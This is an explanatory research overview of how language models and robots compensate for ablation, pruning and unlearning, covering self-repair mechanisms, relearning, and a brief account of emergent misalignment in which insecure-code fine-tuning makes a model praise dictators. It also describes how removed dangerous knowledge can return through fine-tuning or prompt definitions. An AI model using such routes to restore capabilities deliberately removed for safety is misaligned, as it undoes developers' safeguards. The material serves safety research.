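# How neural networks and other adaptive systems compensate for ablation, unlearning and capability removal

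## What ablation, unlearning and capability removal do to a system that can adapt

A system compensates when it recovers performance after losing one of its parts. The remaining parts take over some of the lost work, or the system keeps adjusting until it performs acceptably without the missing part. Engineers build compensation into aircraft and robots, but it also occurs without being designed in neural networks, the learned programs behind current AI systems. This matters for safety because several ways of making an AI model safer involve removing a component, a body of knowledge or a behaviour. If the rest of the system can make up for the loss, the safety measure may not last.

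*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in Nature in 2015) describes a six-legged robot with 18 motors whose gait depends on 36 numbers. Before the robot was damaged, a search program ran 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer. For each way of dividing the time on the ground among the six legs, the program kept the fastest gait it found, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits. The researchers then shortened one leg by half, cut the power to a leg, removed one leg, and removed two legs. A standard hand-designed gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged robot at only about 0.04.

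The robot recovered by trial and error. Its control program tried the gait that looked most promising on the map, estimated the robot's walking speed with a depth camera, and used the result to correct the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeated this until a gait beat 90% of the best speed still predicted anywhere on the map. Across the four kinds of damage, the median recovery took 66 seconds and eight trials. The new gaits reached median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage, while the undamaged robot had reached 0.32 with the same method.

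The program recovered without identifying which leg had failed, but it needed the map. When Cully and colleagues ran a standard search over the 36 numbers without the map, they found no gait that worked. A later six-legged robot recovered by relearning the upper level of its controller instead. In *Hierarchical learning control for autonomous robots inspired by central nervous system* (2024), researchers switched off the control and feedback signals of one leg, and the robot shifted the work to its healthy legs and crossed a gap at a slower stepping rate.

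Suppose an engineer had disabled the leg as a safety measure, cutting its power because the robot moves too fast around people. The control program of Cully and colleagues would respond as it did to the damage, since it detects only that the measured speed is below the predicted one. Within a minute or so, the robot would recover much of the speed the engineer meant to take away. To keep the robot slow, the engineer would have to change something else, such as the stored gaits that work on five legs, the speed estimate, or the program's ability to switch gaits. Whether anything similar happens in a language model depends on what the model has in place of the map and the speed estimate.

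### How a transformer works and learns

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights stay fixed between rounds of training, while the network computes new numbers, called activations, for each input. Intervening on activations therefore leaves the model itself unchanged, but changing the weights affects how it processes every later input.

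Most leading AI models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer for language splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn adds its output to the numbers in the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to an "information highway".

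A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give the others and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Researchers associate MLPs with transforming information and recalling facts. If x is the stream on entry to a layer, A the joint output of its attention heads and M the output of its MLP, the layer computes

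x′ = x + A(x), and then x″ = x′ + M(x′).

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes a transformer's whole computation as the sum of the original token representation and everything that the heads and MLPs have added. It credits this view to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A component is easy to remove because a researcher can drop its term from the sum. The consequences are hard to predict because every later component takes the sum so far as its input, so removing one term also changes the later ones.

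Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage of text, and a number called the loss measures how badly the prediction missed. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out for each weight w how the loss L would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, in a stage called pre-training that takes weeks or months. In fine-tuning they continue from the resulting weights with a smaller, chosen set of examples, or with rewards for good outputs, for instance to make the model answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning moves weights by the same kind of step. Nothing in the formula records why a weight has its present value, so a later round of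 training can undo an earlier one without anyone having aimed at that.

### Four ways of taking something out

Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its output activations before they reach the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method in which a gate multiplies the output of each head and each MLP by one or zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be a component's neutral state. Researchers therefore also substitute the component's average output, its output on a different input, or the constant that harms the model's performance least. They can also ablate a whole layer by passing the residual stream through unchanged, as in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). These methods leave the weights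 intact, so the component works again once the intervention ends. Some researchers instead zero a component in the weights, a practice that *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) contrasts with interventions on activations. This removal lasts until someone changes the weights again.

Unlearning changes a model's weights to stop it from showing some chosen knowledge, the forget set, while keeping the rest, the retain set. The idea began with privacy. When a person withdraws their data, the developer has to remove its influence, preferably without retraining the model from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define unlearning formally. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces follow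 the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if the two distributions are within a stated distance of each other.

People who work on AI safety often use "unlearning" more loosely. Someone who wants a model without dangerous knowledge of biology may have no definite list of training documents to delete, only a set of questions that the model should fail. Methods with this aim lower the probability of particular answers, distort the activations that the questions produce, or train the model to reply that it does not know. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for the strict sense, because a model that withholds an answer can pass a test of forgetting. The looser usage is probably too common to reverse, but their objection to the tests is important for a system that can adapt, because withheld knowledge is still in the model and can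 be recovered.

Editing also changes weights, but with a much narrower target. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) breaks a fact into a triplet, such as "Rome", "is located in", "Italy". A good edit changes that fact, still works when someone rephrases the question, and leaves the model's other knowledge unchanged. The ROME method, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), treats an MLP as a kind of lookup table. It takes the MLP's internal input for the subject as the key and searches for an output that makes the model predict the new answer. It then writes this pair into one weight matrix with a rank-one update, meaning that the matrix it adds is the product of one column and one row of numbers. To change behaviour, such as refusing a type of request, developers usually fine-tune the model with examples or rewards, which is much less targeted.

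Developers can keep a capability out of a model by filtering the relevant texts, such as those about dangerous pathogens, out of the training data before pre-training, so that gradient descent never builds the knowledge into the weights. Exact unlearning tries to reach the same state after training. Filtering is expensive, as Barez and colleagues note, and only those who control the pre-training can do it.

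### How a removed function comes back

A function can return through pathways that the network already has, through further training, or through information that somebody supplies from outside.

A lost function can return through existing pathways without any change to the weights. This happens within a single forward pass, the run from input to output, and requires other components that carry the same information or react when it goes missing. Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for part of what an ablated component contributed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests that a compensating component may simply respond in proportion to the change in its input, rather than detect damage and switch on as the term implies. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* constructs cases that look like self-repair but contain no repair mechanism.

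For example, suppose two components each add 2 to a total when the right answer is yes and subtract 2 when it is no, and the model answers yes if the total exceeds 1. On an input that calls for yes, the total is 4. Zeroing one component lowers the total to 2, and the answer is still yes, so the component looks dispensable. But if a researcher instead replaces that component's output with the -2 it produces on an input that calls for no, the total falls to 0 and the answer becomes no. The component therefore does affect the answer, and the other component adds 2 in every case, so it didn't change to compensate for the loss.

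Further training can restore a removed function if the system has an error signal, a measured gap between what it does and what it is driven to do, and restoring the function would narrow that gap. The robot's error signal was its shortfall in walking speed, and a language model's is its loss. The error signal and the rule that changes the system in response, which for a language model is gradient descent, form an adaptation loop. Adaptive flight controllers use a similar loop to cope with a failed control surface. The loop can restore a removed function even when it is aimed at something else. If a company fine-tunes a model on general biology after unlearning, for example, restoring some of the deleted knowledge may be one of the easier ways to lower the loss. If an ablation stays in place while training continues, the model can learn to work around it.

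Training also requires access to the weights, either directly or through a service the developer offers. A developer that keeps its weights private can decide what further training to allow. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model, and the developer cannot recall it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses.

Information from outside a model can restore a function without changing the weights. Language models can often carry out a task they never trained on if the prompt describes it, an ability called in-context learning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a model that represents a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big, striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, "big" and "striped" still have to stay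 because the model needs them for zebras. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again. Filtering the training data would not have helped, because a model never trained on tigers is what perfect unlearning produces, and it can use the definition just as well.

This requires a different kind of access. Someone has to give the model the missing piece, and the model has to retain enough knowledge and skill to use it. The argument is conceptual, and it is most convincing for things that a short definition can convey. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description, and a field of practical expertise is presumably harder to fit into a prompt than the definition of a tiger. But the user doesn't need to have the missing document. A model with a search tool may find it online, which Barez and colleagues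 raise as a limit on data filtering. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, and they expect those filters to be imperfect too.

How long a restored function lasts depends on how it was restored. A definition given in a prompt works only while it remains in the model's context, and the next user starts without it. A function restored by training is stored in the weights and is available to everyone who uses that copy of the model. Existing pathways can compensate on the first run after an ablation, before any further training.

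None of these routes requires the system to intend anything. The robot's program searched for speed and contained no description of the damage. The two components in the arithmetic example only add and subtract. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss regardless of who altered the weights or why, and a model uses a definition of a tiger as it would any other text. A system with aims could exploit the same routes, so the return of a function does not rule out intention, but it is not evidence of intention on its own.

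## Compensation inside the network when a component is ablated

Researchers first described self-repair in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how the model finishes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The answer should be Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI).

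A logit is the model's score for a possible next token. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. They traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some heads detect that John appears twice, and others use that signal to steer attention away from John. Three "name-mover" heads then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. Two "negative name movers" also attend to the name but lower its score.

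Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name belongs there. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, now had the largest direct influence on the answer. In the intact model, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names, and two had mostly copied John.

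One of the negative name movers accounts for part of the recovery. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), this head's main function across all kinds of text is to lower a token's score when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the passage. This makes the model less overconfident in predicting repeated tokens. Ablating the name movers leaves the head less to suppress, so it subtracts less from Mary's score. The logit difference then falls by less than the name movers had contributed, even if no other head takes over their function. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

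### Measuring self-repair

At the end of a forward pass, a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a set of weights for each possible token to get that token's logit. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is roughly a sum too, with one term from each component. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component's direct effect as its term in the logit of the correct next token. The total effect is the change in that logit when a researcher replaces the component's output and lets everything after it recompute. If nothing downstream reacted, the logit would change by exactly as much as the component's direct effect. Self-repair is the gap between the two changes:

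self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect.

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it reduces this to about zero, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss. If the logit fell by 0.9, self-repair would be −0.4. Rushing and Nanda regard such cases as breakage, in which later components perform worse because of the ablation.

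The formula measures only what a component adds directly to the final scores. A head that mainly supplies information to later heads can have almost no direct effect, so the formula is of little use for judging whether the model can replace that information.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 32-layer member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion weights. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

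The experiment used 1,209 factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport that Honus Wagner plays. McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts. They tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For most layers and prompts, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

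"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports, for example, that when attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed more to the score of the leading token than before. The paper names this effect after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less.

Two toy equations separate these responses. Let u be the input and x a component that normally equals u, and let the output be

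y = x + f(x, u).

For erasure, f = −x. For self-repair, f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

Setting x to zero leaves y unchanged in both erasure and self-repair. In erasure, y is always zero because f cancels whatever x contributes. In self-repair, y is always u because f supplies u when x is removed. The change in y therefore can't distinguish the two cases, even though x contributes to the intact output only in self-repair.

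The compensation in the real model was incomplete. It was strongest at the middle layers, where later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to ablating that layer came from MLPs erasing less than usual, and hardly any came from other attention layers taking over.

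### How general and how reliable the repair is

IOI sentences and factual prompts are narrow samples of text, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one head at a time on ordinary text, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of several sizes. For most of the smaller models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured repair on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest.

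Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every family. It was partial on average, so ablating a head still lowered the correct logit a little. It also varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the rest of the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, which improved the prediction. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted how much the logit would change. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have one clean mechanistic explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

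Their more surprising mechanism requires no other head or MLP to respond. Before it computes the logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream, dividing it by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. This operation is part of a step known as LayerNorm. An ablation usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no other components downstream, the change in the logit is

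Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling raises the original logit by 0.2, and removing the head subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though the output of every other component is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model. On the tokens where the head's direct effect was highest, S exceeded S′ 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% of the time with its average output, and always with zero. For another head in that layer, zeroing the output often raised the correct logit even where the head had been helping. The choice of replacement value can therefore create some of the compensation that researchers measure.

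They estimate that LayerNorm accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, but this number is very rough. They actually calculated the repair from LayerNorm as a share of the head's direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, since the raw ratios were often too extreme to interpret. As they point out, an average of 30% could also mean that LayerNorm more than replaces the head in 30% of cases and does little in the others.

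Their other mechanism is a finer-grained version of the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLPs. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons alone made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

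Different neurons respond on different prompts. For one head in the small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Roughly 40% of the neurons in a final MLP also changed by small amounts that largely cancelled out. A developer probably couldn't prevent this kind of repair by deleting a short, fixed list of neurons.

### The dose law

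*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensating parts already oppose the signal in the intact model and that an ablation only ends this opposition. It doubts that these parts switch on in response to damage. An ordinary ablation can't settle this because it compares the model only with and without the component. At those two points, a part that switches on after a loss can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to its input. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps.

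They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single attribute, and asked four models to judge them: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set the activation of these core neurons to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading.

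At each dose, the researchers measured how much a given downstream unit, such as a neuron in a later layer, contributed to the correct verdict. They propose that this contribution follows

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the unit's contribution at a dose of zero and γ is a fixed slope. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which becomes more helpful as the core signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

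One neuron in layer 27 of the Qwen model has a slope of about −1.16, and its own contribution is about −1.79. It therefore contributes about −2.95 in the intact model, pushing hard towards the wrong verdict, and about −1.79 at a dose of zero. This increase of about 1.16 looks like compensation, but the neuron opposes the correct verdict throughout.

Of the 81 downstream units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the held-out results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in those results, depending on the model. The size of a unit's slope correlated with how closely its input weights matched the core neuron's output weights, so researchers could partly predict, before ablating anything, which units would compensate.

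The same approach worked on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Ten of the circuit's heads come after the two name movers that the researchers varied. Seven of these ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five of the backup name movers. The copy-suppressing head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

This account conflicts with the idea of a dormant part that switches on, as in McGrath and colleagues' toy equation for self-repair. It may also explain some of the apparent noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Every ordinary ablation applies a dose that depends on the prompt and the replacement value, so researchers may be applying different doses without knowing it. Replacing one of GPT-2's name movers with its average output gave a dose of about zero in the typical case, but for 40% of sentence pairs the dose fell outside the range from −1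 to 1 where the law holds.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that LayerNorm rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the compensation in the three units it audited, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, but the paper's experiments replaced the core signal with an opposing one, which need not shrink it. The paper warns that its audit doesn't carry over to deletions, so both numbers could be right for their own kind of intervention.

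The evidence for the law comes from one true/false task, measured at a single token, and one circuit in GPT-2. The researchers chose the 81 units because the units' weights linked them to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion that follows the law may be different elsewhere. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, and a curve predicted the responses at those doses with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error. The response is therefore smooth and roughly proportional rather than strictly linear. The paper acknowledges that a part could still be inactive in the intact model and turn on only after an ablation, but the results make it doubtful that such switches are the usual explanation.

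### Finding the backups

Whether or not a backup is fully dormant, a researcher who ablates components one at a time can easily miss it. Suppose a primary component p and a backup b both have the value 1, and the output is

y = p + (1 − p) · b.

Removing the backup b alone, or changing it slightly, has no effect because b is multiplied by zero while the primary component p is intact. Removing p alone also has no effect, because b then keeps the output at 1. Removing both lowers the output to zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a perfectly dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, sensitivity and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

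Their method measures how much ablating each remaining head changes the model's output, both with the primary components present and with them removed. The head's score is the effect with them removed minus the effect with them present. A head whose ablation has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is. The method compares the model's whole output distribution, so it doesn't require the right answer, but the researcher has to specify which components are primary.

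Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 Small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They judged the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.603, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. Measuring the change in each head's direct effect on the two names scored slightly higher, at 0.971, but requires knowing which names to compare.

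The method seems to detect backups for the particular heads removed, not just a general reaction to damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing the 16 best matches instead gave an average score of only 0.40. LayerNorm's rescaling doesn't explain the result either, since holding it fixed raised the score to 0.983.

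Another test examined whether the backups sustain the behaviour. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Also holding the backups at their normal outputs, so that they could not respond, lowered it by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Ablating the name movers raised the backups' combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already helping in the intact model, unlike the Qwen neuron, which only became less harmful. Both cases fit the dose law equally well, because a head can have a positive contribution of its own and a negative slope, which makes it both a backup and a counterweight.

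Gong and colleagues found weaker support outside this circuit. The scores correlated positively with separately measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight models outside the GPT-2 family, adding the method's selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but in three of those models, adding the next heads of the same type worked at least as well.

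### Repair in larger models

Most of these experiments used small models, and the amount of repair may change with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied this on IOI sentences with six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion weights, that had trained on the same data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result into parts that add up exactly:

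H = D − R − B − N.

Here D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and H is the harm that reaches the output. R is the repair from weaker copy suppression, B is the net change in what all the other heads and MLPs contribute, and N is the effect of the final rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, ablating ten heads produced a total repair of 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs (B) and 0.32 from weaker copy suppression (R).

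Gupta and colleagues compared how the Pythia models responded to the same loss of 0.5 logits. The smallest model restored about 0.55, so its preference for the right name ended up slightly stronger than before. The largest model was still about 0.38 logits below its original level. One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits from the right answer's lead, compared with 0.2 in the largest model.

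The largest model still had backups. In a separate test with a somewhat larger loss, Gupta and colleagues held the most responsive heads at their normal outputs, and the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Yet the net change across all the remaining attention heads had been only 0.07. They suggest that the changes may partly cancel because some heads help while others hinder, but they have not tested this.

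Storing the retrieval heads' weights at lower precision, which damages the heads without removing them, produced the same pattern. If the pattern holds for other tasks, ablating a component would remove more of a capability from a large model than experiments on a small one suggest. The evidence so far covers only name retrieval, and a model with 12 billion weights is small by current standards.

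### Why self-repair exists

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates components in ordinary use, so the ability to compensate has no obvious benefit. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that it helps during training. If gradient descent sometimes breaks a component by accident, the model would do better if other components could fill in, much as if it had trained with dropout. None of these studies tested this "natural dropout" hypothesis directly. It would also explain only the components that fill in, because the rescaling in LayerNorm happens whether or not a model was ever damaged.

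Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers act to reduce its remaining error. When an early head completes a task, later heads capable of the same task have less left to do. Ablating the early head leaves the task unfinished when the stream reaches the later heads, so they do more of it.

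Rushing and Nanda offer three observations in support. When they added some heads' outputs to the same heads' inputs, those heads contributed less, as though the work were already done. The backup name movers also move names in the intact model on other kinds of text. When the backups were given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began to move names on IOI sentences too.

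They acknowledge evidence against the hypothesis. Some circuits need heads to perform different steps in a fixed order, which doesn't look like repeated refinement of one answer. They also had the impression that the model doesn't repair induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Gong and colleagues included induction heads in their tests and found a weak positive signal, so this objection is now less certain.

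The third explanation is that the compensating parts do something useful in the intact model. Copy suppression improves calibration, which means it brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Gupta and colleagues found that in their four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead grew too large in the middle layers and later shrank. They suggest that suppression develops to correct this overshoot. They also examined four models at several stages of training and found that stronger suppression broadly accompanied larger overshoot, but they did not intervene to test the link. If they are right, self-repair is partly a side effect of a correction that the intact model already makes.

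These explanations are compatible. A head that does less when earlier heads have finished a task has a negative slope, so iterative inference would produce counterweights of the kind the dose law describes. Calibration would produce other counterweights. Natural dropout has the least evidence, but researchers could test it by tracking whether components fail during training and whether backups then appear.

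### What a small effect of ablation means

If a developer ablates the heads that seem to support a dangerous capability and the model performs almost as well as before, the ablation has failed as a safety measure, but this doesn't show that the developer chose the wrong heads. Those heads may contribute a lot in the intact model while other components make up for their loss after ablation, as happens with the name movers in GPT-2. Or later components may have been cancelling most of the heads' contribution even before the ablation.

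The developer can distinguish these cases with further measurements. A large direct effect with a small total effect indicates that later components are compensating. Holding those components at their normal outputs shows how much of the result depends on their response. Trying several replacement values helps reveal effects caused by the choice of ablation, and removing the suspected heads before testing the others can reveal backups. If the developer then ablates the heads and their backups together, the capability may fall much further than expected from the separate results.

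Showing that no other backups remain is harder, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of components. Wang and colleagues included the eight backups in their final IOI circuit and still found it incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the circuit's logit difference and the full model's were 3.09 apart, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

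This kind of compensation also has a limit that matters for safety, because a model with fixed weights responds to the same ablation on the same input in the same way every time. Any loss it doesn't compensate for remains until someone trains it again. This resembles what control engineers call passive fault tolerance, in which a fixed design survives a fault because it has margin to spare.

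## Training a network after, or during, an ablation

When training resumes, a network can change its weights to make up for losses that its existing pathways don't cover. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran an early test of this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using three small language models: DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and a 12-layer GPT-2. They first fine-tuned each model for three epochs (passes through the data) on named-entity recognition, which means labelling the people, places and organisations in a text.

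### Retraining a pruned model

Lo and colleagues ranked every neuron by how much its average activation on location names differed from its average on other words. They pruned the top half by setting those neurons' weights to zero, then retrained the model on the same task. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses entities or labels them wrongly.

Pruning lowered DistilBERT's F1 from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two epochs and 0.928 after eight. In a separate test, pruning the neurons most responsive to people's names lowered the score for recognising those names from 0.965 to 0.020, and two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.947.

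The researchers repeated the ranking after retraining to see where the concept had reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the neurons most responsive to location names fell from 22% to 9%, while layer 4's share rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons were spread more evenly across the layers than before. A ranking always puts some neurons at the top, so these figures show where the concept was most prominent but not how strongly the model represented it.

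Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight they included "Maltese" and "Bronze". Lo and colleagues suggest that such neurons were primed to relearn the concept, but caution that the relationship between a neuron's old and new concepts is unclear.

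The experiment shows that a network with half its neurons pruned can learn the task again. It is weaker evidence that a removed concept returns by itself, because the retraining data again included location labels. DistilBERT first learned the task in only three epochs, so its recovery within two doesn't show that any knowledge of locations survived the pruning. A better test would retrain the model on data without locations, then check whether it could recognise them.

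DistilGPT2's F1 fell from 0.434 to 0.385 after pruning, then rose to 0.507 after eight epochs. The model had evidently not finished learning the task before the pruning, so some of its later gain came from ordinary training rather than recovery from the pruning.

The random-pruning control also raises doubts about the ranking. Removing the neurons most responsive to locations lowered DistilGPT2's F1 by about 0.05, but removing the same number at random lowered it by about 0.22. If the ranking had found the neurons most important for the task, random pruning should have done less damage. Lo and colleagues note that the model recovered more slowly from random pruning, and conclude that rapid recovery is specific to pruning concept neurons. But the randomly pruned model also had more performance to recover. They report no random control for DistilBERT, so its collapse might come from losing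 half its neurons, regardless of which ones.

The layer-by-layer results for DistilGPT2 are also inconsistent. Before any pruning, the last layer has 26% of the location neurons in the concept-pruning results, but only 7% in the random-pruning results. The shift to earlier layers is therefore better supported in DistilBERT.

### Larger models and cleaner neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on larger models, though it was not a replication. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, they pruned MLP neurons from four Qwen models specialised in mathematics or programming, with 1.5 billion or 7 billion weights. They mostly removed the neurons least relevant to the model's speciality. They then fine-tuned the models for two epochs with LoRA, a lightweight method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

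When the larger programming model lost 35% of these neurons, its score fell from 85% to 43%, and fine-tuning raised it to 68%. Across the four models, fine-tuning restored between 43% and 59% of the lost points. The models recovered much less fully than DistilBERT, although LoRA can change the weights less freely than full retraining. Siam and colleagues also found that removing about 10% of the most task-specific neurons made performance collapse completely. Retraining after that kind of pruning would be closer to what Lo and colleagues did.

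More recent work suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons have one main function, and Anthropic researchers reported in November 2026 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If so, a developer could remove the neurons for a concept with less damage to other knowledge. But a concept can still involve many neurons, and a neuron's function can change during training, as happened in layer 5 of DistilBERT.

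### Keeping an ablation in place during training

A developer can also ablate something throughout training and lift the ablation afterwards. Researchers have tried this against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code may begin to praise dictators and recommend crimes (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

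These interventions usually target a direction in the residual stream. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers, and the stream's component along it measures how strongly that pattern is present. Some directions correspond to a persona the model can adopt, such as a malicious one.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the component along chosen directions in every forward pass of fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length one, it replaces the stream h with

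h′ = h − (v · h)v.

This prevents two kinds of learning. First, the loss no longer depends on the component v · h, so gradient descent doesn't train the model to raise or lower it. Second, later layers can't learn to make more use of the direction, because the update to a weight is proportional to the weight's input, and the input along v is always zero. Gradient descent therefore has to lower the loss without using v.

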